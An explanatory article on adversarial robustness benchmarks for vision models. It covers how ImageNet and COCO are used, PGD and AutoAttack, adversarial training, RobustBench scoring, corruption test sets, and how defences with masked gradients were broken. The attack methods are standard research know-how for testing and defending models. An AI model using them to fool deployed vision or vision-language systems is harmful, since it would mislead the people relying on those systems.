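# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for vision models: how ImageNet and COCO are used and scored

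## Adversarial examples and the two datasets

An adversarial robustness benchmark measures how well a vision model keeps working when someone deliberately alters its input images. A model can classify most of a test set correctly and still fail on nearly all of the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. Many published measurements use images from ImageNet or COCO, two public collections. Researchers use ImageNet for classification, where the model names one object in a photograph, and COCO for tasks on busier scenes, such as finding every object, writing a caption or answering a question.

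### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the colour values that would produce a label they chose. The altered photographs in their paper look like the originals, but AlexNet labelled all of them as ostriches. Random noise causes far fewer errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half of the digits correctly under noise so strong that a person could hardly make them out, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large.

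An adversarial example, then, is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Most attacks look for one by way of the same optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights and δ the change the attacker adds to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and chooses δ to raise it.

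The condition on the right sets the perturbation budget, ε. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest single entry in δ, so an attacker may change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to ε. Image files usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the natural unit. With ε = 4/255, each value may shift by up to 4 in either direction. Budgets must be small for the test to be meaningful, because an attacker who can change every value by more than half the range can turn any photograph uniformly grey.

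Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small shifts can change a network's output because their effects add up. A unit in a network sums its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If it has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. The total change therefore grows with n, even though each input shifts by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

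### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the vision model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attacks have two main kinds of goal, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines using C(x), the class that a classifier assigns to x. An untargeted attack needs only C(x_adv) ≠ y, any class other than the correct one, while a targeted attack needs C(x_adv) = y\*, a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The ostrich attacks were targeted. Targeted attacks can be much harder on ImageNet, which has 120 dog breeds among its classes, because an untargeted attack succeeds if the model mistakes one terrier breed for another. Papers also differ on which attacks they count as successes. Carlini and colleagues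 note that many require the model to have classified the original image correctly, while others accept any change of answer.

The ε-ball is the usual limit on an attacker's capabilities, but some papers use the ℓ2 norm, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes and so lets a few values change a lot. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker might put a sticker on a road sign and has no reason to stay within ε. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a good score inside the ε-ball is not evidence that a model can withstand realistic attacks such as stickers.

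A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to them and may only be able to send images and see the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can use a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial example on a model they do have and then trying it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works, even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

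A success rate means almost nothing unless it is reported with these rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of one attacker who plants a hidden trigger during training and another who sticks a patch on an object. Their success rates can't be ranked against each other because they measure different risks.

### One PGD step by hand

For a large network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly, so attackers approximate it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. One step is

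x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each colour value increases. PGD keeps only the sign of each rate and moves the value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

This example uses a budget of 4/255, a step of 2/255 and four colour values, with invented gradients. It follows Mądry and colleagues in starting from a random point inside the budget, so three of the four current values already differ slightly from the originals.

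| Colour value | Original | Permitted range | Current | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 116–124 | 123 | +0.80 | 125 | 124 |
| B | 64 | 60–68 | 63 | −0.02 | 61 | 61 |
| C | 200 | 196–204 | 196 | +0.30 | 198 | 198 |
| D | 254 | 250–255 | 254 | +0.01 | 256 | 255 |

The step takes value A to 125, which is 5 away from the original, so the projection moves it back to 124. B's gradient is forty times weaker than A's, but B still moves by the full 2 because the step uses only the gradient's sign. C started at the lower edge of its range and now moves back towards the original. D would be within budget at 256, but the image file can't store that value, so D stops at 255. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new values and repeats the step.

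The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the same idea as PGD but takes a single step of size ε. APGD, which many later papers use, is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

PGD can find an adversarial example but can't prove that none exists, because a failed search may have been too weak. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it. This is why ImageNet evaluations have settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

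### Adversarial training

The most prominent defence is to train on adversarial examples. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

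The choice of attack used during training matters a great deal. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained with their one-step method on MNIST and cut the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way had no robustness against PGD. The networks had learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that a single step produces.

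The results held up better when PGD was used in training. The table gives Mądry and colleagues' figures for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | On the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | On the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | On the network itself | 45.8% |
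| PGD, 7 steps | On a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | On a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The three seven-step rows share a network, a dataset and a budget. Their accuracy ranges from 50% to 86%, depending only on which model the attacker had access to. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

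### ImageNet

By 2014, ImageNet held over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Robustness papers almost always use "ImageNet" to mean ImageNet-1k, a subset that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its 1,000 non-overlapping classes have stayed the same since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers test on the validation images instead. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does this and takes a new validation set from the training images.

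Each ImageNet image carries one label. The organisers searched the web for a class name to collect candidate photographs, then asked crowd workers whether the object was in each one. The answers were accurate, with five errors found in a manual check of 1,500 test images. But a photograph confirmed to contain a desk may also contain a lamp. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators label every distinct object in 10,000 validation images, because the original procedure had checked only one proposed name per image. If an attack changes the model's answer from "desk" to "lamp", the standard robustness score counts the attack as a success even when the photograph contains a lamp.

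### COCO

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, has far fewer classes than ImageNet but much more information about each image. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted ordinary scenes rather than neat portraits of a single object, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car". They gathered 328,000 images and planned 91 categories but released only 80. Street signs, for example, were dropped because they were too ambiguous to label, and shoes because they were too numerous. Crowd workers traced the outline of each object, called a mask, and the smallest rectangle around the mask is the object's bounding box. The average image has 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% in the part of ImageNet labelled for detection.

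Published counts of the labelled objects in COCO vary. Lin and colleagues counted 2.5 million, while *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 1.5 million in 330,000 images, more than 200,000 of them labelled.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected the captions separately, as *Microsoft COCO Captions* describes. Crowd workers wrote five per image and had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without guessing what might happen next. The researchers collected 40 captions for each of 5,000 test images, because automatic caption scores agree better with human judgement when they are based on more human captions.

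COCO's organisers also withhold the test annotations, and researchers split the remaining 123,287 images of the 2014 release in different ways. Detection papers mostly report on val2017, the 5,000 validation images of the 2017 release, which leaves 118,287 for training. *Survey of Visual-Semantic Embedding Methods for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval* (2021) gives the same split as standard for matching images with text. Captioning papers use the Karpathy split, named after Andrej Karpathy, first author of *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014). It sets aside 5,000 images for validation and another 5,000 for testing, as in *Exploring and Distilling Cross-Modal Information for Image Captioning* (2020). The rest are available for training, though *Image Captioning with Deep Bidirectional LSTMs* (2016) used only about 80,000 of them. The Karpathy test set and val2017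 contain different photographs, so "5,000 COCO images" could mean either.

Papers also use two smaller datasets, PASCAL VOC and Flickr30k. PASCAL VOC is a detection benchmark older than COCO, and its 20 object classes are all in COCO too. Its 2012 edition has 21,738 images. Flickr30k has 31,783 photographs with five captions each, and papers usually keep 1,000 photographs for validation and 1,000 for testing.

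### Why so many attacks use COCO

An attack on a classifier succeeds by changing its answer, but a detector can fail in more ways on a scene with several objects. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, report objects that are not there, or shift the boxes. Researchers can check for each of these errors using COCO's boxes.

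Researchers can use COCO's other annotations to test other tasks on the same photographs. The masks are for segmentation, where the model must mark each object's pixels. The captions are for captioning and for retrieval, where the model must pick the matching caption for an image, or the matching image for a caption, from a pool. Question-answering sets such as OK-VQA also use COCO images. A research group that attacks a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, can therefore measure several kinds of damage on one collection of images.

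ImageNet's organisers wanted to measure object recognition, and COCO's wanted to move it towards whole scenes; neither dataset was built to test adversarial robustness. Both supply clean photographs and correct answers, so a robustness paper has to add the attack and a protocol that sets which images to use, the perturbation budget, the number of steps, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. For instance, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) sampled 1,000 COCO images for their main captioning test, gave the attacker full access to the weights, set ε at 1/255 or 4/255 and ran 500 steps of APGD, the most they could manage. They also had to decide what counts as a wrong caption, since COCO has five correct captions per image. They used one of the five as the text that the attack should make less likely.

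Different groups can reasonably make different choices. In object detection, Winter and colleagues found that papers differ so much in their datasets, measures of success and ways of limiting the perturbation that a thorough comparison of the published attacks was nearly impossible.

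## Measuring robust accuracy on ImageNet

ImageNet classification has a standard robustness test, while object detection papers share few conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) describes a public leaderboard that tests every listed model in the white-box setting with the same images, perturbation budget and attacks.

### The evaluation step by step

An evaluation for RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard goes as follows:

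1. Take the 5,000 test images. They are a fixed random sample of the 50,000 validation images, because strong attacks are too slow to run on the full set.
2. Apply the model's own preprocessing, for example resizing to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224. The attacker alters the image that comes out of this step.
3. Set ε to 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, whatever the model's input size.
4. Classify the unaltered images. The share that the model gets right is its clean accuracy, and every image it gets wrong already counts as a failure.
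5. Run the first attack on the images that the model got right, then run each later attack only on the images that have survived so far.
6. Divide the number of images that survive every attack by 5,000.

The top model in the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software correctly classifies 3,931 of 5,000 clean images, a clean accuracy of 78.62%. After all the attacks, it still classifies 2,984 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 59.68%.

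An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two attacks might each leave a model at 50% accuracy but fool it on different images, so an attacker who tried both would push accuracy below 50%. Croce and colleagues criticize DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, partly for reporting averages over several attacks.

The budget of 4/255 is a convention. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen values small enough that the correct label should stay the same. RobustBench treats preprocessing as a design choice, like the architecture, so attackers do not search exactly the same space on every model.

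Repeated runs give nearly the same robust accuracy. For one ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, four runs with different random seeds gave a mean robust accuracy of 25.31% with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. The evaluation took 1.6 hours on one GPU. A different version of the image-processing library has a larger effect and can change a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight images.

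### Gradient masking

PGD needs gradients that lead towards higher loss. A defence can make those gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model then gets a high robust accuracy only because PGD failed to find the adversarial examples.

Early ImageNet results had a related problem, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called label leaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, they adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and found that the models resisted single-step attacks but could do better on adversarial examples than on clean photographs. The attack used the correct label to compute its change to each image, and the models had learned to exploit regularities in those changes.

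In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

Two of the six defences were for ImageNet. One resized each image to a random size and padded it randomly with zeros before classifying it. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the model had classified correctly, and they dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. A single gradient reflects only one random draw of the resizing and padding, so it is unreliable for the next draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, using Expectation over Transformation, and accuracy fell to 0.0% at ε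 = 0.031, about 8/255. Accuracy was still 0.0% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

The other defence transformed each image using methods such as compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, or rebuilding it from small patches of clean images. Its strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy under the developers' attacks. Several of these transformations have no usable gradient. Rounding a colour value, for instance, gives the same output for most small changes in the input. Athalye and colleagues applied the transformation normally when classifying the image, but computed the gradient as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. This approximation reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest ℓ2 budget the developers had considered.

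Gradients can also become useless when a defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as a loop that searches for a cleaned-up version of the image. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large over so many steps.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
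- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that their list of signs might miss some cases of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that the signs don't cover every case and so can't support a conclusive test. They were mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network.

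### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A skilled attacker can often get around masked gradients, but usually has to adapt the attack to the defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is designed so that anyone can run it without tuning. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model.

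**APGD on cross-entropy.** APGD tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which developers normally use to train classifiers. With PGD's fixed step size, the loss tends to stop rising after a few iterations, so APGD adjusts the step as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε, which is 8/255 on ImageNet, to search widely. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after about 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and it did not halve the step at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far and refines it with smaller steps.

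**Targeted APGD on the DLR loss.** Whatever the step size, an attack that uses cross-entropy can fail when the model's logits are too far apart. Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives each class, and its answer is the class with the highest one. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the next three have 8, 4 and 2, and the remaining classes have a negligible effect on the probabilities. The correct class then has a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's answer, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

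The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another. The targeted version is

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_t is the logit of the target class, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. In the example, with the runner-up as the target, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3), or about −0.29. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/700, which is the same number.

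AutoAttack runs this attack nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. Any wrong answer still counts as a success. On the ImageNet model in the table below, Croce and Hein measured 32.0% accuracy with the untargeted form and 27.7% with the targeted one.

**FAB** looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer and succeeds if that change fits within the budget, whereas the two APGD attacks look for any adversarial example inside the budget. FAB uses gradients of the logits, and Croce and Hein report that it can work even on models with masked gradients. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB, again with nine target classes, because the untargeted version computes gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

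Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random changes to an image and uses the model's output scores to decide which changes to keep, with a limit of 5,000 queries. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where the other three attacks fail because the model's gradients are misleading.

Croce and Hein's results for one adversarially trained ImageNet model, on 1,000 validation images at ε = 4/255, were:

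| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 27.7% |
| FAB, targeted | 28.4% |
| Square Attack | 46.8% |
| All four, worst case per image | 27.6% |
| The developers' own evaluation | 33.38% |

On this model, the other three attacks together break only one image in 1,000 that the targeted DLR attack misses. They matter more on models where one of the attacks fails badly. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, mostly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In the worst case, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did. For targeted DLR, the largest gap was under 12 points.

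AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Only two of the 49 were ImageNet models, and their scores fell by about six and seven points, so the largest drops were on smaller datasets. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

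### RobustBench's exclusions and flags

AutoAttack works best on models with usable gradients, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. Its rules correspond to the three types of gradient failure that Athalye and colleagues identified.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, such as those that round their input to a few levels. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, so they would not work on most inputs to such a model. Someone could design an attack that approximates the missing gradient, but Croce and colleagues doubt that anyone could standardise the method.

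It also excludes models with random components. These may give different answers to the same image, so the definition of robust accuracy changes. Attacking them with a gradient averaged over many random draws often works, but not always.

The remaining exclusion is for models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Evaluators usually need an attack with hand-designed loss functions for each such defence.

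The rules would exclude both of the ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but they may also exclude some good ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some random defences have a mathematical guarantee. They restricted entries to keep the scores reliable, and say they will lift the restrictions if someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded models. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

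AutoAttack can still overestimate the robust accuracy of a model that satisfies the rules. The software warns the evaluator when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (ten of 5,000 images) after the gradient-based attacks. A black-box attack should not add much after three white-box ones, so this is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one CIFAR-10 model, whose developers' reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. They measured 18.50% with AutoAttack, and 7.40% when they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one.

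The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which attackers design for a specific defence after studying how it works. If an adaptive attack brings accuracy below AutoAttack's figure, the leaderboard reports the lower number as well. These attacks matter because developers who know the standard test could, deliberately or not, tune their defences to it. For the same reason, two models with equal AutoAttack scores may not deserve equal confidence if outside researchers have attacked only one.

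### The ImageNet leaders

The list below comes from version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench software, as of May 2026. Croce and colleagues list 30 ImageNet entries at ε = 4/255, including one undefended model for comparison. Swin-L is a large transformer, ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network, and ResNet-50 is an older, smaller convolutional network.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
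|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | MixedNUTS (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 25 | ResNet-50, from a 2020 paper | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 27 | ResNet-50, from a 2019 software library | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 30 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

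MIMIR builds on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. MeanSparse modifies a trained model, and MixedNUTS combines two existing classifiers without training them further.

First and second place differ by only 0.12 points, or six images, so their order means little. The gap between the top five and the older ResNet-50s is far too large to dismiss in the same way. Robust accuracy has roughly doubled since the 2019 model, but the networks have also become larger and more modern, so better training methods can't account for the whole gain. One 2023 paper has entries for four sizes of ConvNeXt, whose robust accuracy rises from 49.46% for the smallest to 57.70% for the largest.

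Robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy. Among the ResNet-50s, the best robust entry is 12.5 points less accurate on clean images than the one with ordinary training. The top-ranked robust models beat that ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images, but they are much bigger networks.

RobustBench has leaderboards for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so their scores are easy to confuse. The top CIFAR-10 model in the same software version has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but that is for tiny images in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. RobustBench also ranks ImageNet models on corrupted images, such as those in ImageNet-C, but this test doesn't involve an attacker.

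The list may be out of date, since none of its ImageNet entries is dated later than 2024. Croce and colleagues also note that the full leaderboard contains a few more models than the software does. The list lacks AdvXL, a family of models that scales adversarial training well beyond ImageNet, so the top entry may not be the best published ImageNet result. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe AdvXL's two training stages. The developers first train the model on adversarial examples from a web-scale collection of images with text, teaching it to match each image to its text. They then continue adversarial training on ImageNet.

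Malik and colleagues tested AdvXL themselves while choosing a robust encoder for vision-language models. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's features to those of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then measured classification accuracy on a range of datasets under ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The two AdvXL models kept much more of their accuracy than networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. This suggests that the larger training set helps, but the result doesn't belong in the table because the perturbation budget was a quarter of RobustBench's and ten steps of PGD are a far weaker test than AutoAttack.

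### Success rates in transfer-attack papers

Papers on transfer attacks aim to compare attacks, whereas RobustBench compares models. These papers typically use about 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget larger than 4/255, compute the adversarial examples on one model, and report the attack success rate on other models, most of which have no defence.

Success rate is easy to convert to robust accuracy, and vice versa, when both are measured on the same images with the same attack. AutoAttack made the leading RobustBench model misclassify 947 of the 3,931 images it had classified correctly, a success rate of 24.1%. The success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 is 100%, since that model's robust accuracy is zero.

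Suppose a new transfer attack succeeds on 80% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget larger than 4/255. A defender can conclude that hiding the model's weights gives little protection against that attack. But the result adds almost nothing to what is known about the ResNet-50's robustness, because an attacker with the weights already succeeds on every image at 4/255. The transfer attack failed on the other 20% of images only because its particular perturbations did not carry over to this model.

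Transfer success also depends on the source model. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between undefended models, and from undefended models to robust ones, but poorly from robust models to undefended ones. A stronger white-box attack may transfer worse. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, so they recommended single-step attacks for black-box use. A transfer success rate therefore describes an attack together with a pair of models. Readers can use these rates to rank attacks from two papers if both papers use the same source, target, images and budget.

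Papers may also calculate an attack's success rate over different totals. If a model classifies 765 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 612 of them, the success rate over those 765 images is 80%. If the paper instead counts every misclassified image out of the full 1,000, and the 235 earlier mistakes remain mistakes, the rate is 84.7%. The model's accuracy under attack is 15.3% in both cases.

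A low attack success rate against a defended model is even harder to interpret, because a defence can look far stronger against a transfer attack than against the same attack computed on the model itself, as with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

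## Fixed test sets: corrupted, shifted and naturally hard images

A researcher can save the altered images from a transfer attack and test every later model on them. Several well-known robustness datasets are also fixed sets of images, though nobody computed these to fool the model under test. They contain photographs with added noise or fog, drawings and sculptures of familiar objects, or ordinary photographs that an older model got wrong.

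AutoAttack computes new images for each model, so two models on RobustBench's leaderboard face different pixels under the same rules. With a fixed set, every model gets the same pixels. But a fixed set is not a worst case for a model that arrives later, because nobody has searched for the inputs on which that model is weakest. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the two quantities roughly as follows:

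corruption robustness = average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here f is the classifier, c is a corruption such as blur, b is the perturbation budget and P is the probability of a correct answer. Ideally, the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. A model can fail completely on one rare corruption and still have a good average, whereas in an adversarial test a single successful perturbation δ is enough for an image to count against the model.

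| Set | Test images | Content | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 altered versions | Simulated noise, blur, weather and digital damage | Mean corruption error |
| COCO-C | 5,000, each in 75 altered versions | The same corruptions | Mean performance under corruption |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | Error rate |
| COCO-O | 6,782 | Six kinds of shift, from bad weather to sketches | COCO AP and effective robustness |
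| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | Unaltered photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong | Accuracy |

### Simulated corruptions: ImageNet-C and COCO-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. Three are types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and four are types of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom). The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group has contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Where possible, the corruption varies between images. For example, the fog pattern is different in each image.

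Some corruptions are much harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a similar scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet:

CE for corruption c = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, with 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

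A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each model's clean error before dividing. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% on clean images to 80%, and a ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 62%. The ResNet-50 scores 62/80, or 78%, on the ordinary ratio, a clear improvement over AlexNet, but 104% on the relative one, because its error rose by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5.

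The corrupted error rates in that example are invented, but ResNet-50's actual relative mCE was 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Some other networks did better, including ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which had a relative mCE of 80.1.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions and five severities to COCO's val2017 images to make COCO-C. Their scores don't need a reference model:

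mPC = average COCO AP over the 75 corrupted versions

rPC = mPC / COCO AP on clean images

COCO AP is the standard detection score and runs from 0 to 100. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) determines a detector's rank, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of its clean score that the detector keeps on corrupted images. The table shows four of the detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested, with points lost calculated from their figures. A detector's backbone extracts features from the image.

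| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Hybrid Task Cascade scores far higher on rPC than the first Faster R-CNN, but the two lose almost the same number of points on corrupted images. Whether it is more robust depends on whether robustness is judged by the ratio or the difference. The second and third rows are easier to interpret because those detectors have nearly equal clean scores, and the one with the stronger backbone does better on corrupted images by both measures.

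Under the rules of both benchmarks, developers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well models perform on corruptions that were not in their training data. Developers can tune a model on four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The score doesn't show whether a developer followed the rule, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly if they trained on the test corruptions.

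### Changes of style and setting: ImageNet-R and COCO-O

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as paintings and drawings, which ImageNet's organisers had told their annotators to exclude. The images came mainly from Flickr searches for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students then checked the labels. The set covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Results are usually reported alongside the error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on the photographs and 63.9% on the renditions.

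Mao, Chen and colleagues built a similar set for detectors, *COCO-O*. They searched the web for COCO's 80 object categories in six settings: weather, painting, handicrafts, cartoon, tattoo and sketch. A search for "cartoon + dog" mostly returns pictures of one large dog in the middle, so they also used longer queries such as "cartoon + dog + car" to get busier scenes. The images have 26,624 labelled boxes.

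A detector's overall COCO-O score is the average of its COCO AP in the six settings. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. It did best on bad weather (25.1) and worst on sketches (9.8), which lack colour and texture.

Detectors that do well on COCO also tend to do well on COCO-O. To separate robustness from general quality, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and got a slope of 0.45. A detector's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

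effective robustness = COCO-O AP − 0.45 × COCO AP

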